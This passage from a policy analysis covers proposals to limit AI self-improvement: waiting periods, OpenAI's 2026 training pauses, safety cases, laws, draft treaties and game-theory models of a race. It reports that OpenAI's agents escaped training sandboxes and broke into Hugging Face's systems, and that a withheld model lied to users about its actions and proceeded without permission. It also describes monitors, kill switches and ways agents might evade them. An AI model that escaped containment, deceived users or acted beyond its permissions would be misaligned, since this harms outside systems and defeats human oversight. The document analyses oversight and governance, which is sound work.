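A company that waits alone may fall behind its competitors. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, explains that each week of restraint gives competitors a chance to release a better model and attract customers, investors and researchers. Google has released four Gemini 4 frontier models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker. A legally required wait would bind all American companies, which would remove much of this problem among them and leave their ranking roughly unchanged.

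The waiting period would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of them. If each wait were lost time, a six-month lead would be used up by two 90-day waits or 13 14-day waits, and a 12-month lead by four 90-day waits. The real loss would be smaller, because people and older models would keep working during each wait. Amodei also wants tighter controls on exports to China, so that its developers could not use the time to catch up. A 90-day rule would therefore depend on those controls, or on an agreement with China, much more than a 14-day rule would.

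Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that large companies can afford many lawyers and will write the rules to keep newcomers out. This is a fair worry about audits and licensed testing, which Amodei also proposes and which cost small companies proportionally more. It applies less to the waiting period, because Amodei would regulate only companies at or near the frontier, and a wait is the biggest setback for whoever has the best new model. But a newcomer that caught up with the leaders would have to wait too, just when it most needed to move quickly.

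It is also unclear whether Anthropic will support the law it describes. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the research organisation LawAI, agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but notes that the company has so far backed only one federal bill. That bill would have overridden some state laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. To test Anthropic's support, Bullock suggests writing the strong bill that the essay describes and asking the company to say publicly whether it backs it.

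Le Pogam also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control it. A fixed wait leaves officials little to decide, but an agency that could renew a 90-day wait indefinitely could ban a model's use in research without saying so. A law could require the agency to publish its reasons for an extension, set a maximum extension and let companies appeal to a court. Each safeguard would also make it harder to hold back a dangerous model when the evidence was incomplete.

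Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, have nearly the opposite concern. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably judge a model's future dangers, so approving models one by one could give reckless companies official assurance that their models are safe. A waiting period avoids some of this problem because it applies to every new model that meets the definition, whether or not the model looks dangerous. But the problem returns if companies and the public treat the end of the 90 days as proof that the model is safe.

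### Making only the leader abstain

In June, before either essay, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed a different limit in a thread that Willison reproduced. The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for work on frontier AI, and everyone else would have access to it. Howard said the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing and that no single company would gain a dangerous advantage. He accused Anthropic of doing the reverse by using its best model for its own research while making it less useful to others who wanted to build frontier models.

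The proposal would prevent a runaway process inside the leading company, but the frontier could still advance. Suppose company A's best model scores 100 and company B's scores 95. A abstains from using its model to build the next one, but B uses A's model to build one that scores 105. B then has to abstain, and A uses B's model to build one that scores 110. The frontier has advanced twice without either leader using its own top model. The leader could also keep working with its second-best model, which might be almost as good.

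Howard's rule would need a trusted ranking that included unreleased models, since a company could otherwise keep its best model secret. Giving everyone access would be risky if the model was good at breaking into computer systems, and Anthropic already restricts its Mythos model to vetted organisations for similar reasons. A waiting period does not require competitors to share anything, but it would not stop the leader from keeping its advantage.

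Howard wants to open self-improvement to as many people as possible, not slow it. He argued that a company that has the best model and calls for a slowdown should start by not using that model itself. Anthropic's rule requires this for 14 days at a time, but it does not give competitors the access Howard wanted them to have.

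## OpenAI's training pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped parts of its training in August 2026 and again in September. It restarted when it judged its own safeguards good enough, rather than on a set date. It also cancelled the release of a new model. OpenAI's written policy has a rule for halting development when AI speeds up AI research too much, but the company did not cite that rule for any of these decisions.

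### The written limit on self-improvement

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out what the company must do as its models become more dangerous. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines AI self-improvement as the ability to accelerate AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable. Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical.

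A model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. OpenAI must then apply stronger security controls, but it may continue development.

Critical means recursive self-improvement, which the framework equates with fully automated AI research. A model can reach it in either of two ways:

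- Leading indicator: the model is a superhuman research scientist.
- Lagging indicator: the model brings about a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and the pace lasts for several months.

OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

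The framework gives four weeks per generation as an example of the faster pace, which implies 20 weeks in 2024. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would complete about three generations, or more than a year of progress at the 2024 rate, before it met the lagging indicator. Anthropic's threshold is double the old pace and OpenAI's is five times, though OpenAI's response is far more drastic.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay from May 2026, argues that the threshold is too permissive. It also says nobody can measure it, because OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement or said how many months count as several. The essay proposes that OpenAI halt once a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person two months, as measured by an independent body. That limit would be easier to check, but somebody would first have to assemble a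 set of two-month tasks and time skilled people on them.

The essay also objects to a "built-in escape hatch". OpenAI decides which safeguards would meet a Critical standard, so it also decides when a halt ends. A separate clause lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. A Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

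By September 2026, OpenAI had what it called an automated research intern. The system could do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents did 3.1 working days of work for every eight hours of human labour in the research organisation, although they rarely did high-level planning. This seems close to the High threshold, which would not have required a pause, and well short of Critical. OpenAI wrote that month that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement "is not happening today", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

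In August, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In the 2025 version, OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. But it was still using the 2025 definition when a model reached Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September, and it appears not to have released a new version by the end of November.

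### The August pause

The pauses followed incidents in which OpenAI's agents escaped the closed environments where the company was training or testing them. In July, some of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

In response to the July incident, OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company soon restored a more restricted way of running code, then reviewed each workload separately.

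On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model in development that was not involved in the July incident. It paused any Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Axios first reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, as were many Astra workloads. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, partly to gather the evidence OpenAI wanted before starting the large run. Fortune (2026) adds that other research and work on customer products continued.

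OpenAI did not say in the announcement who had made the decision. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly defended the decision, writing that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Days earlier, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report.

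Before starting the large run, OpenAI wanted to validate its safeguards and collect more evidence that its models were aligned. It did not publish a score that the models had to reach. Amelia Glaese, its vice-president of research and safety, said that workloads would wait "as long as it takes", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed the pause. She argued that a company should have enough time to meet a safety bar rather than a fixed delay, The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports. That is a good argument for a bar that outsiders can see, but OpenAI set this one itself and decided when it had met it, as Anthropic later did with its pretraining delay.

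OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting the new safety and security requirements in place. Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). On 1 September, the company confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

It is debatable whether OpenAI complied with its framework. The framework requires a halt to further development, but OpenAI allowed work on Astra to continue wherever that work met the new security standard. In OpenAI's defence, the finding of 7 August was only preliminary, and the duty to halt lasts only until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Under a stricter reading, OpenAI would have had to stop all Astra training until someone had checked those safeguards.

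The published evidence of alignment also concerned the existing version of Astra, not the future versions that OpenAI was about to train in the large run. In simulations based on the July incident, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to reach forbidden targets in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. But further training can change how a model behaves.

The pause held back the training of OpenAI's next models but may have done little to slow AI-assisted research on how to build them. Help Net Security reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, while the largest run was on hold. OpenAI said the increase coincided with wider use of its coding agent and with more available computing power. The pause may have freed some of that computing power, though this is a guess.

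### The September pause

On 20 September, a model in training gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's expanded monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. When OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident through the same system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face. Detection had improved, but containment had failed again, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its large run under tighter network restrictions.

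This time, OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models. The pause did not cover less capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

The pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on a policy statement that OpenAI published on 18 November. If OpenAI counted from the day of the incident, work resumed around 1 October. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also treated the pause as over in an essay of 30 November. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports them as saying that the company had used the pause for safety and security work, and that pausing had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Neither report mentions a test that the models or the safeguards had to pass before work resumed.

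By November, OpenAI was training its frontier models without live internet access and having teams of its strongest models try to break out, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company had also built a "Control Room" that can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of a command. IT之家 explains that the control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research project has no shutdown mechanism of its own. The experiments with self-editing coding agents also pointed to keeping the stop command outside the program it has to stop.

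A person still has to order a pause. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent could therefore keep running for about an hour without anyone breaking the rules. In September, the first human review began much sooner than that.

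### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the models in the September pause. In passages reproduced in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, pressed on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

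OpenAI stopped only the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It hoped to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning and build later GPT-6 models from it. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI set no condition for releasing Astra itself, but its successors will in effect have to do better on the tests. If OpenAI keeps training versions until one passes, it will be optimising for those tests, as happens when a team repeatedly uses any held-out test.

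A model that is never released can still write code and run experiments for its developer, so cancelling a release does not in itself limit self-improvement. In a September statement, OpenAI described a separate control on internal use, an alignment evaluation that Astra had to pass before it could be used more widely inside the company. A model that failed such an evaluation could do much less of the work on its successor.

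### Which threshold stopped anything?

| Decision | Trigger | Threshold OpenAI cited |
|---|---|---|
| July: no code execution or internet tools in research clusters | Incident | None |
| 7 August: no Astra work below the new security standard | Cybersecurity tests | Possible Critical in cybersecurity |
| August: two-week training pause, and hold on the largest run | Incident and cybersecurity tests | Possible Critical in cybersecurity |
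| September: 11-day pause | Incident | None |
| September: GPT-6.1 Astra withheld | Alignment tests | None |

OpenAI's self-improvement threshold did not trigger any of the pauses. In August, OpenAI mentioned rapid progress in its internal research only as a source of added urgency. This does not prove that the threshold is useless, since by OpenAI's account no model had reached it, but it remains untested whether OpenAI would obey it.

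The cybersecurity threshold did have an effect, and it also matters for self-improvement. The framework warns that a model able to get past sandboxes and monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk. An AI research agent needs to run code, and if it can also break out of the environment where it runs that code, people may no longer be able to limit its research.

Incidents are a less dependable trigger because they work only if people notice the failure and it does limited damage. Research could also accelerate fivefold without any agent breaking into anything, in which case neither the July nor the September trigger would have gone off.

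### A safety case for each training run

On 29 September, OpenAI published its guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it counted training as part of development.

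A capability threshold lets training continue until somebody shows that a model has become dangerous. Requiring a safety case reverses the burden of proof, so a run cannot proceed until somebody shows that it is safe enough.

OpenAI's guidelines cover reinforcement learning only. From the descriptions by thezvi and in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the case for a run would have to support five claims:

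1. Training does not reward misbehaviour. People and AI agents check the training data for problems, and the scorer penalises attempts to exploit the task. The scorer does not see the model's written reasoning, because training on it could teach the model to hide its intentions.
2. The model behaves well in tests. These include worst-case stress tests and checks on whether the model recognises that it is in a test, with set results that block further progress.
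3. The model cannot get out. Staff use partly trained versions of it to attack the sandbox and the surrounding systems, then close the gaps they find.
4. People will notice misbehaviour and stop it. Live monitoring alerts someone on call and can pause the run automatically, while the agents' records go into storage that nobody can alter.
5. The remaining risks are acceptable. Staff write down their objections and how the run might fail, and the company can return to an earlier version of the model.

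The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, all OpenAI employees, would approve the run, and thezvi would also give the board and ordinary technical staff a veto.

The argument depends heavily on whether the safeguards fail independently. Suppose that a model tries to escape in 1 run in 100, that the sandbox fails against 1 attempt in 100, and that monitoring misses 1 escape in 10. If these failures are independent, an undetected escape happens in

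0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00001,

or 1 run in 100,000. But if the skill that gets a model out of the sandbox also lets it evade the monitor every time, the figure rises to 1 in 10,000. These numbers are invented, and a real safety case would need evidence for each of them and for their independence. That evidence is hardest to get for a model more capable than any that people have tested.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new levels of capability bring new complexity. So in September they were more a goal than a requirement. By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that models needed a safety review before moving from research to employee use, and again before release. The Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, with oversight by the board's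 committee. OpenAI had also just given four outside organisations access for independent assessments. One, METR, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### Objections and OpenAI's answer

thezvi calls the guidelines a good list but doubts that following all of them would make a sufficient case for a much more advanced AI. One of his worries is that the method works by listing risks, and a list can leave out what nobody has thought of. OpenAI had already met this problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that the existing evaluations had not covered. OpenAI turned those failures into new tests before it restored limited access. thezvi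 also wants OpenAI to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it, which would give people warning before anything gets out.

Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, thinks OpenAI assumes that reinforcement learning must go ahead and then tries to minimise incidents. He thinks it should train only if it can guarantee not to interfere with other people's systems, and says that any difficulty in giving that guarantee is the company's problem. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who sued OpenAI in November, said that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", and that the company's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

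OpenAI says it will slow or stop work on systems it cannot adequately safeguard, as it has done before. The pauses partly support this, since OpenAI stopped valuable work without a court order and withheld a model it could have sold. But both training pauses came after a failure, and OpenAI alone decided that each could end. Heelan's standard would have required the tighter isolation before the July tests began.

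Altman and Brockman's other answer is that OpenAI often makes these decisions without knowing whether its competitors follow similar standards. They propose shared capability thresholds that a company may pass only after showing that it has sufficient safeguards. The first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. To measure capability, they favour perplexity, used with other evaluations. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text:

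perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, and N is the number of words. A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower one.

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the essay does not specify where the first limit should be, who would verify that companies respected it, or what would happen if one did not. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Developers now train much of that reasoning through reinforcement learning, the kind of training OpenAI paused in August. A threshold based on perplexity alone could therefore miss much of the progress that made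 those pauses necessary.

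## Legal limits, proposed bans and international agreements

Anthropic and OpenAI can change the limits they set on their own research, and neither can impose those limits on its competitors. A law would bind every developer in its jurisdiction, and a treaty could bind developers in several countries. But legislators have so far done more to make companies report risks than to limit what they may build.

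### What the statutes reach

To limit self-improvement, a statute has to cover models that developers use only internally and let an official order a stop. Explicitly naming automated AI research as a risk also helps.

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These developers must test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers and to demand that they restrict or withdraw a model. But these powers concern models on the European market, and the Act exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market, so a model used only by its developer's own researchers may fall largely outside it. The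 Act's preamble mentions models that train other models, and the code of practice that developers can follow to show compliance lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities to consider.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes further in regulating how companies use models internally. It covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally gets around their oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period would allow up to six generations of models between two summaries. The law does not mention automated AI research, and it gives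 no official the power to halt training or internal use. The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles California's law but gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a safety incident. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws called recent cases of agents cheating on tests and hacking companies a "warning shot". California's law would help officials learn about such cases, but it lets the company decide whether to stop.

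President Trump signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is not a law and no court can enforce it, so it is closer to the companies' own safety policies than to SB 53.

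### A bill to ban superintelligence

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which is meant to stop AI development without depending on a company's judgement. According to Common Dreams, the bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place.

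The permanent ban sets a limit on a model's level of capability, which is hard to define. Today's models already outperform nearly everyone at some tasks and remain unreliable at others. A court would have to know which abilities count, and whether to compare a model with an average person, the best expert or humanity as a whole. A developer might also break the law unknowingly, because nobody can measure a model's abilities until training has produced them.

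The pause would limit self-improvement more than the ban in practice, because it would apply well below the banned level and officials would only have to recognise advanced development, not superintelligence. However, it would end once regulations were in place, which could be before anyone had solved the safety problem or long afterwards.

The bill had not become law by the end of November, when Casar promoted it in response to Amodei's proposal for a 60-to-90-day wait. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

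### A treaty that counts chips

An American law cannot bind a Chinese developer. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Its main limits concern computing power:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or give an existing model more than 10²³ operations of further training.
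- Developers may carry out training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, but only under monitoring.
- Anyone who owns a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, must register it and keep it where inspectors can monitor it.

The cap is a tenth of the training compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold. It is also well below the compute used to train the leading models of 2023.

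The size of the cluster and the size of the cap fit together. In typical use, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Sixteen of them would reach the cap after

10²⁴ / (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about five years. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would get there in about seven hours. Small unregistered clusters are therefore of little use for breaking the rule, but inspectors would have to watch large data centres continuously, since a company could hide a forbidden run among the computations it performs for customers.

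Training compute is fairly easy to count because it is the product of four numbers: how many chips a developer uses, how fast they are, how much of that speed the run achieves, and how long it lasts. The chips come from a small number of factories and need a lot of electricity. Computing power is also becoming the scarce resource. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Vincent Conitzer (2026) describes asking an AI system, as an ordinary user, to train the largest language model it could. It built one from scratch after a single prompt, then tried improvements when he asked. The result was not very good, which he attributes to the small scale of the model it could train.

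Algorithmic progress has no such physical trace, and it makes a fixed cap on training compute less restrictive over time. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved roughly every eight months. At that rate, after about 27 months a training run at the cap would produce a model that today requires ten times as much computing power. If AI doubled the pace of progress, this would take about 13 months.

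For this reason, the draft treaty would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. A ban on research is much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because a researcher can pass on an idea in conversation and may need very little equipment to test it. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved itself without training any model, so an inspector counting training operations would have recorded none. Inspectors would need interviews, whistle-blowers and intelligence work to find out what researchers were doing, and they would have to distinguish forbidden research from ordinary computer science.

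MIRI believed its proposed treaty would prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it immediately, but conceded that better methods could weaken it and that the political will did not yet exist.

### What governments have asked for

By September 2026, a group of governments was at least willing to discuss the institutions and procedures such a treaty would need. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) carries the names of 22 leaders and ministers, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess risks, and they want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states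 together "when capability thresholds are crossed".

The United States and China did not sign the statement, and neither did Britain, France, Japan or India at the launch, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). The signatories therefore did not include the countries that host the leading developers. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) adds that the statement is not binding, creates no agency and leaves the thresholds for later negotiation. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that the leaders did not suggest a slowdown. If the institution they propose were created, crossing a threshold would only lead to a meeting.

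The leaders did not mention recursive self-improvement. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, had gone further two weeks earlier. On 7 September, he called on the countries that host or supply AI development to agree on red lines for what the technology may never do, as The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reports. A week later, he wrote in an open letter that voluntary self-regulation was "nowhere near sufficient". Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'* (2026) quotes him as saying that the few states with leading AI companies have a particular obligation to hold those companies accountable.

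Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for limits on AI, writes in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (2026) that Türk also urged countries to press companies to limit RSI from now until research has made it safe. Brakel wants governments to invest at the same time in hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China.

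Türk is clear about what should be limited and sets a condition for ending the limit, but someone would have to judge when the research is good enough. Pressure from governments is also weaker than an order. In July, employees of several competing AI companies also asked Washington to support international tools for pacing development. Fortune (2026) reports that they singled out AI systems that design their successors faster than anyone can understand or control.

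### Four minimum duties

In 2024, an international group of scientists proposed a red line: no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, object that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. A person who clicks "approve" on every change satisfies the wording. After a two-day workshop with 20 experts, they proposed four duties that leave self-improvement legal. The first two should be in place by the time agents automate most of a company's research and engineering:

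1. Developers thoroughly understand how they train and test their systems and why they consider them safe, even when agents do the work.
2. Developers can detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting training runs that nobody authorised.

The other two should be in place by the time agents can dramatically accelerate progress towards catastrophic capabilities:

3. Developers quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks that emerge from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models they use only internally.
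4. Developers have strong enough security to stop outsiders, employees and AI systems from stealing their critical software.

The duties address specific ways automated research could go wrong. An agent with the wrong goals might falsify a safety experiment, put dangerous material into its successor's training data, or fail to report bad behaviour in a model it was grading. Developers who understood the experiments would have some chance of noticing. An agent could also misuse computing power by taking chips meant for ordinary experiments and using them to look for ways around its monitors. A stolen model is a lasting problem because whoever has it, or the model itself, could keep improving it.

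Clymer and colleagues set their first threshold at the point where giving up AI agents would reduce a company's productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers would. If half the staff do half the work, a company reaches this threshold once agents more than double its output. Informal polls of Anthropic's staff suggest that the company is far beyond this point, but the polls are weak evidence.

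The second threshold is stricter. To cross it, agents must be able to reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, perhaps within a year, with help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. They must also be able to do this with less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training. "Catastrophic" means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. Clymer and colleagues accept that AI may never cross this threshold, since improvements in software alone may not bring such rapid gains.

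The duties are modest enough that researchers at American and Chinese institutions jointly endorsed them. Some companies and legislators have already moved towards them. OpenAI's monitoring serves the purpose of the second duty, and California's reports on internal use cover part of the third. But a developer could carry out all four duties and still improve its models at any speed. Telling a government about a danger also achieves little if the government has no authority to respond, and Clymer and colleagues say that rapid intervention might require new legal powers. They describe the thresholds as tools for communication, not triggers for action. They warned in 2025 that most of the safety practices would take more than two years to prepare.

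### Conditions that nobody could agree on

A law that allows AI self-improvement under certain conditions has to specify those conditions. In October 2026, Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, took part in an attempt to write some at an event run by the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI. The organisers asked his working group to list specific, achievable conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement (RSI). One member declined to take part because they could not imagine any reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet over two sessions.

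The many proposed conditions had little in common. Some were practical, such as fixing weaknesses in computer security. Others were research problems that may take decades, such as gaining a deep understanding of how to align more advanced AI with what is good for people. One condition, which Conitzer does not think was a joke, would have ruled out an AI that sends out space probes and takes over most of the universe.

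Definition was part of the trouble, because the group had to ask whether a process counts as RSI when people still supply the hardware or approve each step. Conitzer doubts that such approval would mean much if people no longer understood what they were approving. He compares it to a judge deciding on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges already tend to defer to simple programs on familiar questions, an engineer is unlikely to overrule a far more capable system when it recommends its successor.

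Conitzer thinks a deeper reason was that members were imagining different outcomes. In the mildest version of a successful takeoff, RSI produces a stronger form of today's AI that can easily hack systems and prove theorems but mostly stays in the digital world. Better computer security is a sensible condition for that outcome. In another version, AI runs factories and builds robots but still reasons in terms people can follow. In the most extreme version, people can no longer understand what the AI is doing and could not give it useful guidance even if it asked, which he compares to consulting a dog about which country to move to.

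Conditions that suit one of these outcomes may be useless for another, and Conitzer knows of no good argument for expecting any one of them. He would therefore make clarity about which outcome to expect one of the conditions. He also doubts that people can avoid this problem by having AI do the alignment research. As their last piece of alignment work, people would still have to build the system that takes over the research, and do it well without knowing which outcome to prepare for.

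A legislator can respond to this disagreement by allowing nothing until the experts agree, which may mean a very long ban. Or the legislator can list the conditions that almost everyone accepts, such as better security, and risk treating them as sufficient. The four minimum duties could also be mistaken for sufficient, though Clymer and colleagues call them a bare minimum.

### Two parties deciding whether to start

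People at the FAR.AI event also disagreed about why companies and countries might start RSI despite the danger. Some described the situation as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had held back. Others, including Geoffrey Irving, rejected that description, and Conitzer worked out when each view is right.

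In his model, two parties each decide whether to start RSI. Starting brings a benefit of 1 to the party that does it. Each process that anyone starts also does expected harm r to both parties. If the harms add up, one party's result is:

| | The other party starts | The other party holds back |
|---|---|---|
| This party starts | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
| This party holds back | −r | 0 |

Starting improves a party's result by 1 − r, whatever the other party does, so both start if r is below 1. With r = 3/4, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each ends up with −1/2 when both could have had 0 by holding back. With r = 1/4, both also start, but each gains 1/2, which is better than if both had held back. With r = 3/2, starting hurts the party that does it, so neither should start even if the other does.

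The harms from two RSI processes may not be additive, though. Perhaps RSI always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. A second process would then add no risk to the first, and if both parties start, each gets 1 − r instead of 1 − 2r. With r = 3/2, a party that expects the other to hold back should hold back too, since starting alone would bring −1/2 instead of 0. But a party that expects the other to start should also start, since it would get −1/2 instead of −3/2. The game is therefore a Stag Hunt, in which it is stable for both parties to hold back or for both to start.

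Conitzer compares AI developers to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, but neither would light one if living there alone. Each reasons that if the other is lighting candles anyway, the house will burn or not regardless, so they might as well enjoy the light. Conitzer suggests that the neighbours might have drifted into this seemingly absurd situation by lighting tiny, harmless candles for years, until one day the shops had only large ones. AI developers have likewise grown used to pushing ahead with less ambitious systems.

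He expects the harms from the two processes to add up only partially. The same arithmetic applies to a middle case, in which the second process adds half as much harm as the first.

| | Harms add up fully | Second adds half | Second adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both start, and both gain | r below 1/2 | r below 2/3 | r below 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1/2 to 1 | 2/3 to 1 | Never |
| Each should do what the other does | Never | 1 to 2 | r above 1 |
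| Neither should start | r above 1 | r above 2 | Never |

The type of game determines what a law or treaty has to do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with r = 3/4, starting is worth an extra 1/4 whatever the other side does, so a party will break a promise to hold back unless it expects a penalty of more than 1/4. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty has to exceed 1/2. In the Stag Hunt, no penalty is needed, because each party wants to hold back as long as it is confident the other is doing so. Verification could be enough to provide that confidence.

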